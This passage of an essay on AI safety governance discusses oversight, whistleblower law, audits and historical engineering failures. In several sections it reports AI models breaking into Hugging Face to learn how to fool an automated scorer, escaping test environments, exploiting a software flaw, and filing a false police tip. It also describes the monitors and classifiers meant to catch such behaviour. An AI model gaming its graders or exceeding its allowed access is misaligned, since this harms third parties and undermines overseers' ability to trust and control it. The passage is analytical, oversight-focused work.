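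On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI had been a victim of the attack, while the evidence of its own models' part in it was on its systems and in files the models had stored elsewhere. Three days later, responders compared the credentials they had found with those Hugging Face had reported stolen, and made the connection within hours. Nobody had compared them earlier because nobody had suspected a link.

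OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly on blame. The technical report says that with hindsight some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the shorter account says they "should have", which is closer to an admission. The shorter account adds that weaknesses in how staff escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. Both accounts come from the company under scrutiny, though METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour separately (see "Self-certification and independent audit"). More documents may come out, since Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company and that other states had asked it to preserve internal records. Such records could show whom the May team told and how many similar alerts the on-call staff had already dismissed as harmless. Without that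 number, it is hard to judge how unreasonable the June decision was.

### New rules for stopping a test

OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart. It has also connected its automated monitors, which read the models' written reasoning and actions, to a system that alerts researchers and security engineers at any hour. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

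The 30-minute rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, the reverse of what happened the night before the Challenger launch. On-call staff no longer need to be sure of a danger before they act. But the rule covers only alerts the system ranks as most severe, and June's alert about unusual network traffic might not have been one of them.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but its investigators improved the monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. If the current system includes those improvements, its success on that incident is weaker evidence that it would catch the next one. An earlier alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and OpenAI had already received an alert two weeks before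 the break-in.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, when the company's new classifier detects a model trying to escape a test environment, it blocks the action and ends the task before alerting a human. Anthropic therefore relies less on the person who receives the alert, since a tired engineer who dismisses it at night can no longer let the action through. However, the classifier does not stop behaviour that it fails to recognise.

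### Anthropic and the false murder tip

On 18 July 2026, while OpenAI was still unaware of its models' part in the break-in, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and that the model filled in a form on a police site. The police learned of the tip from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days after it was sent. They then found it in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators.

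Two days after that call, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers this and other cases in which its models ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms or got around restrictions. Some cases involved American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said that it had notified each agency and briefed the White House, and that the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact.

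The 81 days include the time Anthropic took to find the tip and the time it took to tell the police. Better monitoring would shorten the first delay. A fixed deadline for telling anyone affected would shorten the second, and would matter even if every manager at the company already knew. At OpenAI, monitoring tools and staff had noticed the problem weeks before the break-in and the failure came afterwards, so faster detection would have helped Hugging Face less than it would have helped the Philadelphia police.

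Anthropic had been searching its records for break-ins, and its first scan had missed one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second, much wider search of about 481 million transcripts. Simple filters picked out 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those for signs of unauthorised access. This search found the four known incidents and no others as bad or worse. The transcripts could still contain a false tip without contradicting this result, because Anthropic considers such behaviour much less severe than a break-in.

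The police instead judged the incident by how it could have affected grieving families and investigators who might have followed the tip. Neither view is unreasonable. But if a company ranks incidents only by what they reveal about its models, it may be slowest to address the ones that matter most to outsiders. This incident did no visible harm mainly because of the spam filter, which Anthropic did not control.

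### Critics inside the company

Kroll and colleagues recommend dedicated senior safety roles, acceptance of in-house critics, and records that let investigators trace the reasons for a decision. They warn against treating any of these as something a company can simply install. That warning applies to senior safety roles. The leaders in OpenAI's July incident had authority but lacked information, so another senior person relying on the same summaries might have made the same decision. A senior safety officer would help more if they could see raw alerts from every department and had time to compare them.

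Kroll and colleagues call in-house critics "curmudgeons". Their job is to question safety claims and imagine how a project could fail. They can do this most systematically through an assurance case, a written argument that a technology is safe enough for a stated use, with specified evidence for each claim. The company assigns some people to make the claims, others to attack them, and someone to settle the dispute. One study that Kroll and colleagues cite found a sociologist particularly valuable as the critic.

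Appointing an official dissenter can also backfire. In experiments on group decisions, a participant told to play devil's advocate usually has limited effect, because the others know the objections are part of a routine. Sincere objectors are harder to dismiss, but a company can't make someone sincere by appointing them. It can only avoid driving sincere objectors out and decide in advance what their objections will trigger. Kroll and colleagues think deciding in advance is the decisive step, because otherwise staff have to argue the same point again each time.

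Large internet companies already do something similar by setting an "error budget", the amount of downtime they will tolerate over a period. Once a service exceeds it, engineers can delay new features until the service is stable again. Executives can usually override the delay, but doing so is deliberately awkward and requires a written review afterwards. The method works partly because downtime is easy to measure and costs the company money. An AI developer could set a similar limit on the number of times models breach a test environment. But if a breach harmed someone else, the developer would bear only part of the loss, so it would have less reason to keep to the limit.

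Traceability means that someone can follow a design or decision back to the requirement, evidence and person behind it. Software engineers automatically keep a history of every change to their code, but often record the reasons for larger decisions haphazardly, if at all. If the 7 July restart had been traceable, there would have been a record of who approved it, what evidence they had seen and which questions were still open. To list the open questions, somebody might have had to ask the on-call staff what they had found in June. Kroll and colleagues concede that record-keeping can become a ritual, that a large volume of irrelevant documents may be worse than none, and that whether documentation reduces risk is still an empirical question. Their recommendations draw mainly on past disasters and safety research, which provide good reasons to try these measures but no estimate of how many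 accidents they would prevent.

A simpler measure is to require a written reply to every written safety objection. The Rogers Commission found no reply to two memos that repeated Leon Ray's objection to the shuttle's joint design. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a formal procedure for employees who disagree with a technical decision. The employee can file a written opinion, a panel reviews it, and a senior manager must answer in writing. The panel includes someone from a list the employee suggests, and the employee can appeal. A manager who has to sign the reasons for rejecting a warning may think harder about them, and can't later deny having received the warning.

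Written replies work best when managers hear a warning and brush it aside. They help less with structural secrecy, because an employee who sees a puzzling detail rarely thinks of it as an objection. The May team, for example, might have had only an odd detail to report.

### Reporting without blame

American aviation's system for collecting reports of odd details grew out of one airline's failure to share a warning with another. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a Virginia mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning TWA's.

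The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot, controller or mechanic describes an incident to NASA, whose analysts remove identifying details before adding it to a public database. They also alert the FAA and the industry to urgent hazards. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person filed a report within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents, or anyone found to have committed another violation in the previous five years.

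The system has received more than two million reports. A few matching reports from different airlines can reveal a danger that each airline would have taken for a fluke, much as in the example of the three employees. But the reports are not a measure of how common a hazard is, because people choose what to report and the waiver gives them more reason to report some events than others.

An AI version of the aviation reporting scheme could collect near misses from several developers, including puzzling behaviour like what OpenAI's team saw in May. It would cover more than today's announcements, which companies tend to make only after a serious incident. But the protection it offers would need to be different. Pilots report because the FAA can punish them and promises not to. AI engineers have no licence to lose and mostly fear their employer, while the employer fears lawsuits and bad publicity.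 Kroll and colleagues say that protected reporting must be safe for the individual and have consequences for the organisation. Giving companies immunity for what they reported might produce more reports, but it would weaken the liability that encourages them to test carefully. Protecting individual employees instead, and keeping their reports out of disciplinary proceedings, would avoid most of that conflict.

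### What whistleblower laws protect

No-fault systems only work if someone is willing to listen. Whistleblower laws protect employees who report a danger their employer would rather keep quiet. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreements. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of lawbreaking, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

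California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills that gap. It protects employees of frontier AI developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. An employee who shows that the report contributed to their dismissal wins unless the company shows by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

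SB 53 would have done little for the team that saw the message board in May. The team's members may not have had the right job description, and nobody could reasonably have expected that board to lead to 50 deaths. Other California law protects employees more widely, but mainly when they report a suspected violation. SB 53's most useful provision for smaller warnings is probably the anonymous internal channel that large developers must provide. The company must send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern and inform its officers and directors at least once a quarter. The monthly updates are a form of written reply, but a quarterly summary would be too slow for a case like OpenAI's, in which 23 days separated the June alert from the discovery.

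The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would cover more people and more warnings. It would protect employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that could let someone steal the technology, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to be illegal or threaten a minimum number of deaths. Employees could seek reinstatement and double their lost pay, and companies could not use contracts to make them give up these rights. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to go further than current proposals.

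Another federal proposal could weaken protection in California. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would override state AI laws for three years. Whether that would include SB 53's employment rules depends on the final wording. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in Congress, and any that do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

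Even with a strong law, it can be hard to prove why an employee was dismissed. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies, and not because of her objections. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and colleagues may decide to keep quiet whichever account is true. A similar dispute followed OceanGate's dismissal of an employee who had criticised its submersible (see "Outside advisers consulted late or without power").

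Research on corporate fraud suggests that whistleblowers are useful and often punished for speaking up. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than auditors (10%) or the stock market regulator (7%). Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been dismissed, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. That figure probably overstates the usual risk, because cases in which managers listen seldom become public. Surveys of US federal employees between 1980 and 1992 also covered people who reported quietly. In those surveys, the share of identified whistleblowers who said they had suffered retaliation ranged from about a sixth to over a third.

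Money also affects whether employees report wrongdoing. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the law often lets a whistleblower keep part of what the government recovers, but only 14% in other industries. SB 53 offers no such reward. A reward would be harder to design for AI safety, since preventing an accident doesn't recover any money that could be shared with the whistleblower.

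Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch examined more than a million reports that employees of American companies made through internal hotlines. Companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid smaller settlements. The hotlines may not fully explain the difference, because well-run companies probably receive more reports and also get into less trouble. Still, the finding is a reason not to be reassured by an AI developer whose staff report very little.

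## Self-certification and independent audit

Hotlines and whistleblower laws help only if an employee notices a danger and reports it. Regulators can look for dangers themselves, but they rarely have the staff to examine everything, so they let developers do some of the checking. Under self-certification, a developer or its employees judge whether its product meets the standard.

### Why regulators delegate

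American aircraft makers have checked some of their own work on the government's behalf for decades. The people who best understand a new airliner's flight controls usually work for the company that designed them, and a government agency struggles to match their pay. In 2019 the acting head of the FAA told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the certification itself. Delegation is also faster, since a company's engineers don't have to wait for an official to approve each drawing.

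The safety record under this arrangement was good. US airlines went more than nine years, from February 2009 to April 2018, without a passenger dying in an accident.

Delegation weakens a check partly because the checker and the designer have the same employer. The regulator's review may also come to depend on the developer's. Suppose the developer's engineers miss one serious fault in five, and the regulator's engineers, working from scratch, also miss one in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, 4% of serious faults get past both. If the regulator's engineers accept the developer's analysis half the time, 12% get through. If they always accept it, their review catches nothing and 20% get through.

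### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its A320, the main rival to Boeing's 737. A new aircraft would have taken Boeing years longer to build, so in 2011 the company decided to put new engines on the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the MAX was the 12th derivative of the original design, and the FAA approved it by amending the existing certificate. Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the expense of retraining their 737 pilots. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training.

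The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was at a steep angle to the airflow. Boeing corrected this with software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which tilted the horizontal part of the tail to bring the nose down. The first version could tilt the tail by 0.6 degrees and worked only at high speed, when sensors showed both a steep angle and strong acceleration. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, dropped the acceleration condition and let it tilt the tail by 2.5 degrees. The software could also act again after a pilot had corrected it. The aircraft had two angle sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single false reading could now set it off.

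Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and respond within about four seconds. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA.

Some of the Boeing employees who knew about that test were authorised representatives, whom the company pays to check an aircraft's compliance on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 people in this programme, and the FAA office that supervised it had about 45. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey did not ask specifically about MCAS. In 2013, Boeing staff had feared that calling MCAS a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training, so they decided to describe it to outsiders as part of an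 existing system, and an authorised representative agreed.

The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew of the 2016 change, but that its key certification engineers and the people who set training requirements did not. On the day Boeing's managers approved the change, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let the company leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the agency agreed. Prosecutors later charged him with deceiving the FAA. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change either, and a jury acquitted him. If his lawyers were right, this was partly a case of structural secrecy inside Boeing.

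On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. That December an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX would have about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if the problem was not fixed. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another false sensor reading. The two accidents killed 346 people on board.

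FAA managers had also overruled the agency's engineers on other matters. Several specialists thought the cables that move the MAX's rudder needed better protection from the fragments of a broken engine, but managers accepted Boeing's case for leaving them as they were. That decision played no part in the crashes, but it is evidence of Boeing's influence over the agency. Giving FAA engineers the final decision would not have stopped MCAS, because the relevant engineers did not know enough about it to object.

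The House committee called the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient" and blamed regulatory capture, meaning that the agency had come to serve the company it was supposed to regulate. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report. By contrast, a panel appointed by the Transportation Department concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was sound, and that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not necessarily have made it safer. The panel's view has some merit, because the assumption about pilots' reactions was consistent with the FAA's own guidance and independent engineers might have made it too. But those engineers would have been more likely to question it if Boeing had told them about the 2012 test.

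Boeing put the direct cost of the grounding at about $20 billion. The pressure to keep up with Airbus outweighed the prospect of such a loss, probably because Boeing's managers, like NASA's, thought the danger was small.

### Delegation after the crashes

The MAX returned to service in the United States in late 2020. Boeing had changed MCAS so that it compares both angle-of-attack sensors and acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and pilots now train for it in a simulator. That December Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and the FAA to approve authorised representatives individually. The agency may no longer delegate the review of certain new or critical features until it has examined the assumptions behind them. The law also penalises managers who pressure representatives.

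The FAA also took back the job of issuing the final airworthiness certificate for each MAX. This did not prevent the accident of January 2024, when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX because workers had not refitted its bolts. The bolts belonged behind the cabin wall, where an official signing a certificate at the end of production could not see them. The FAA has continued to delegate work to Boeing since the crashes, but with closer supervision. In 2025 it renewed Boeing's authority to act on its behalf until mid-2028. That September it also began letting Boeing issue some of the final certificates again, with the company and the agency taking alternate weeks.

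### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

One alternative to self-certification is to make the developer hire an outside auditor. The Indian state of Gujarat has required this of its most polluting factories since 1996. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested whether the auditors told the truth and whether different incentives would make them more honest.

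Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state regulator. An audit firm could work for the same factory for only three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify a firm that filed false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

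The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
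4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the engineers', and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for soot and dust from their boilers, and 73% of all readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit. When independent engineers measured the same pollutant, 59% of readings were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

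The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at factories in the new one, so the improvement did not come only from recruiting more honest auditors.

Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each part contributed, because every factory in the new system got the whole package. But auditors in the new system reported more pollution from the first season, before their pay depended on accuracy, so the first three parts together must have had some effect. When the accuracy bonus began, their reported readings jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, with no similar jump under the old system. The bonus probably helped too, although something else could have changed at the same time.

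The parts also probably depend on one another. Without repeat checks, auditors can simply pocket a higher fee, and repeat checks alone do little if factories can still choose a lenient auditor. Random assignment doesn't help much if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. Most importantly, nobody can pay auditors for accuracy without repeating some of their work.

Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations at the factories in the new system, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The number of factories within the limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made nearly all the reductions. Those factories had the most to fear from honest reports, since the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off the electricity, mainly for readings far above the limit. Better audits would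 probably have achieved much less if the regulator had never punished anyone.

The experiment lasted two years, and over a longer period auditors might have learned to collude with the engineers who checked them. The regulator found the experiment convincing enough to adopt random assignment in 2015. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* notes that the regulator had been involved from the start and had approved the changes the researchers tested.

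### Auditing AI companies

Brundage and colleagues cite the 737 MAX as a warning against self-certification and propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. The levels differ in what the auditor can see and how much the auditor must trust the company.

| Level | Typical length | Access | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, its written reasoning, some internal documents | Undisclosed models, staff who ignore the written rules, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
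| 2. Moderate | Months at least | Some of the models' internal workings, sample logs, decision records, interviews across the company | Problems in areas not sampled, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years | All models, and any process or decision the auditor wants to examine | Very sophisticated deception, tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | As above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware tests and surprise inspections by several teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

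They recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. When they wrote in January 2026, the upper two levels still needed research, and they thought the third might be ready in early 2027 at the earliest. They cite METR's work on an earlier Anthropic report about sabotage as an early example of the first level. Several of the co-authors work for METR or Apollo Research, which would be likely to carry out such audits, so they have a stake in the proposal as well as relevant experience.

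Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an audit can be right about one model and wrong about the overall risk. A company might control its public chatbot well but give an internal research model far more freedom. That is close to what happened in the Hugging Face break-in, where an unreleased prototype led the attack. An auditor who tested only OpenAI's public products would not have seen the prototype.

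Their plan is less definite about who should pay. They say payment should never depend on the audit's result and, at the third level, must come from someone other than the company being audited. For lower levels, they want companies and auditors to disclose their financial ties, and they call for progress on other payment models by the end of 2026. They also want auditors to avoid relying on any one client. Other industries usually cap a single client's share at 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees. If all clients paid the same, an auditor would need at least seven to stay below 15%, and there may not be seven frontier developers willing to hire one.

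An approach like Gujarat's might avoid this problem. Developers could pay into a common fund, and an oversight body could assign the auditors and have a second team repeat some of their work. Brundage and colleagues already propose much of this. They recommend an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American body that oversees the auditors of listed companies, and suggest that it could check an audit by having someone else redo it with the same access.

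The comparison with Gujarat has limits. The experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, enough for random assignment to work. AI has far fewer qualified auditors, so the same ones would keep being assigned to the same companies. Engineers can remeasure a factory's waste water ten days later and expect a similar result, but two competent teams may disagree in good faith about whether an AI model is dangerous. An auditor paid for agreeing with a second team might report what it expects that team to find.

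### The METR and Redwood investigation

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate its models' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much outsiders with good access can learn even in a short time. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI arranged conversations with staff and supplied about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning.

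The investigators used these records to find that the models attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. This goal would have been difficult to establish without the raw reasoning. Press reports had said that the models were trying to steal the answers to a test, but the investigators found that the models could already produce those answers. The report also states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, which gives readers some protection against selective editing.

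But OpenAI decided which period to examine. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, describes 7–13 July as the period the company "defined as in-scope". Redwood Research's version of the report gives a longer range, from 26 June to 13 July, but the transcripts were mainly from the July week. That week was a sensible choice for studying the models, since it included most of the attack and three people could hardly have covered two months in six days. It was a poor choice for studying the company, whose staff had seen warning signs in May and discovered their models' role only on 20 July. OpenAI's own account is still the main source on why the early warnings had no effect.

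The investigation had some of the access of a second-level audit by the standards of Brundage and colleagues, but it was shorter than a typical first-level audit and did not assess the company as a whole. METR fairly called the access an excellent precedent, but companies could also copy the restrictions. An outside group that sees everything from one week cannot tell whether that week was typical. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents and count them. METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes.

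Letting the investigators choose some of the dates would be a simple improvement. Even one extra week picked at random would have given them something to compare with the attack, and OpenAI could not have known in advance which records they would read.

### Objections to independent audits

There may not be enough auditors. Few people understand frontier models well enough to audit them, and many of these people work for the developers or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialists for particular tasks, and that academic researchers could train for the work. They would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company but let other team members own shares if they disclose them. This is a reasonable compromise for now, but a similar argument led the FAA to rely on Boeing's engineers. If the only person who understands a system has a stake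 in its success, readers will know about the conflict of interest once it is disclosed, but it will still exist.

Governments could employ the auditors instead, and Britain and the United States already test some models. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments could hire enough experts or keep up with the technology, and they don't want one institution to have too much power over AI. They would have private auditors do the work while governments set minimum standards and punish negligence. Financial auditing works this way, and its failures at Enron and Wirecard, which both collapsed after accounting frauds, show that private auditors need close supervision too.

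Companies worry that auditors will leak trade secrets, or that a thief could steal a model through the auditors' systems. Other industries manage similar risks, such as when one company considers buying another and a separate team examines confidential records without passing them on to colleagues who might misuse them. AI auditors could work at the developer's offices or on monitored computers, as researchers from METR and Redwood did on OpenAI's premises. Software that lets auditors run tests without seeing the secrets is less mature. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such tool, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

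The need for secrecy is a better reason to limit what is published than to limit what auditors can see. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board, and in some cases to regulators, and publishing a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors already can.

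The objection that audits will turn into box-ticking is harder to answer. Once passing an audit depends on particular measurements, companies have a reason to improve those measurements instead of safety. AI also changes faster than most official standards. Gujarat's auditors filled in a standard form that covered the right measurements, but they often made up the numbers. Brundage and colleagues propose setting fixed goals for an audit but letting auditors choose their own tests, keep them secret from the company and follow up anything suspicious.

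Auditors' discretion makes audits harder to game but also harder to compare, and a lenient auditor can defend almost any conclusion as professional judgement. Repeating some audits would help expose such leniency, as would requiring auditors to write down what would count as a failure before they see the results.

A shallow audit could make matters worse if it protected the developer in court. Some proposals would limit a developer's liability in return for an audit. Brundage and colleagues warn against offering broad protection for a superficial check by unqualified auditors, since the developer would then have less reason to look for faults the auditor had missed.

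## When outside criticism can still change a technology

An independent auditor with full access can still arrive too late to change much. But David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that intervening early is also difficult. While a technology is young enough to control, he argued, nobody can know enough about its harmful social consequences to justify controlling it, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

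This is the Collingridge dilemma. It amounts to an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can predict a technology's effects well until many people use it.
2. Once many people use it, changing it is slow and expensive.
3. Critics therefore speak either when they know too little or when they can change too little.

One of Collingridge's examples was the car. In the early 1900s a British royal commission thought the car's worst problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads. By the time anyone could measure what cars did to the air and the climate, people had built suburbs that were hard to live in without a car.

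### How well the premises hold

The car fits the first premise because its worst effects depended on what hundreds of millions of people did with it. Physical hazards are often easier to foresee. Leon Ray objected to the design of the shuttle's booster joints four years before the first flight. In 1925, American public-health scientists warned that lead in petrol would slowly poison the public, yet the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped only in 2021.

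Collingridge claims only that early critics cannot know enough to *justify* control. How much they need to know depends on what they are asking for. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth taking when the probability of the loss is above C/L. A precaution that costs 1% of the possible loss is therefore worth taking if the loss is more than 1% likely, while a ban that costs half as much as the loss is justified only if the loss is more than 50% likely. Early critics can often justify a cheap precaution, even if they can rarely justify a ban.

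Collingridge would have objected to this calculation. According to Genus and Stirling, he thought that such probabilities hide how little people know about a new technology. His objection has merit, because nobody in 1905 would have listed climate change among the car's possible harms. But it is much weaker once somebody has identified the hazard.

The second premise is about entrenchment, the way other activities come to depend on a technology. Genus and Stirling think later writers have neglected three further obstacles that Collingridge described. Competitors concentrate on improving the same design and stop looking for alternatives. Large, inflexible systems take a long time to alter. Experts who work for organisations with a stake in the technology grow dogmatic about it. In the case of leaded petrol, for example, Robert Kehoe was so dominant an authority on lead in the 1930s that his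 findings led the field to accept the wrong limit for safe exposure.

However, late change is sometimes affordable. Manufacturers had sold chlorofluorocarbons for decades when two chemists warned in 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to cut production in 1987, and substitutes made the cuts much cheaper. The second premise is therefore strongest when there is no substitute.

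### Collingridge's own answer

Collingridge thought control was possible. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he assumed that people will always make mistakes, and concluded that they should prefer decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct cheaply. He called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its control cost. When nobody knows this cost in advance, he recommended the option with the lowest fixed costs, because abandoning it wastes less money. Ten small power stations are easier to give up than one giant one, though the giant one may produce cheaper electricity. His warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. The space shuttle was one of his case studies.

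Collingridge also described the hedging circle, in which a cautious forecast can entrench the technology it seems to justify. Energy planners who fear a shortage assume that demand will grow quickly and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers then use more energy because it is plentiful. The forecast comes true, so further expansion again looks like the safe choice.

His general rule was to avoid decisions that society cannot take in small steps. Genus and Stirling point out that some problems, such as climate change, seem to need large and rapid changes. Small changes can add up to a large one, but Genus and Stirling admit that the tension remains.

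Their more damaging criticism is about power. Collingridge wanted groups with different interests to share control of a technology, each with a veto. But he did not explain how to decide who counts as affected, how to bring those people into the decision, or how they would influence it against stronger opponents. A reversible design is of little use to critics if only the developer can reverse it. Vetoes can also make decisions less reversible, because a group that profits from a mistake could block its correction.

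Genus and Stirling propose democracy, with more participation by citizens and more open disagreement among experts. That may be the right goal, but it leaves most of the gap unfilled, and they acknowledge that later approaches to responsible innovation have not fully resolved the same questions.

### The best time to criticise

Two invented curves illustrate what Collingridge's advice could achieve. Let t run from 0, when work on a technology begins, to 1, when it is fully entrenched. Suppose critics' knowledge of its effects grows as t, and their leverage, meaning how much anyone can still change, falls as 1 − t. If useful criticism needs both, its value is the product, t(1 − t). This is zero at the beginning and the end, as the dilemma suggests, but peaks at 0.25 halfway through.

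If developers keep the design flexible, leverage might fall more slowly at first, as 1 − t². The peak then rises to about 0.38 and comes later, at t = 0.58. If they instead study the effects early, so that knowledge grows as √t, the peak also rises to about 0.38 but comes earlier, at t = 0.33.

| | Value at t = 0.1 | Highest value | Value at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither measure | 0.09 | 0.25 at t = 0.50 | 0.09 |
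| Flexible design | 0.10 | 0.38 at t = 0.58 | 0.17 |
| Early study | 0.28 | 0.38 at t = 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Both | 0.31 | 0.53 at t = 0.45 | 0.18 |

Flexibility and early study raise the peak equally, but they help different critics. Early study triples the value of criticism at t = 0.1 and adds almost nothing at t = 0.9. Flexibility nearly doubles the value of late criticism but barely helps early critics. A developer that expects to hear from outsiders only after release should therefore put more effort into flexibility.

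The curves leave out authority. A well-informed critic can arrive at the ideal moment and still lack the power to stop anything. The curves also show leverage only falling, but a disaster can restore it, as when regulators grounded the entire 737 MAX fleet within days of the second crash.

### The atomic scientists

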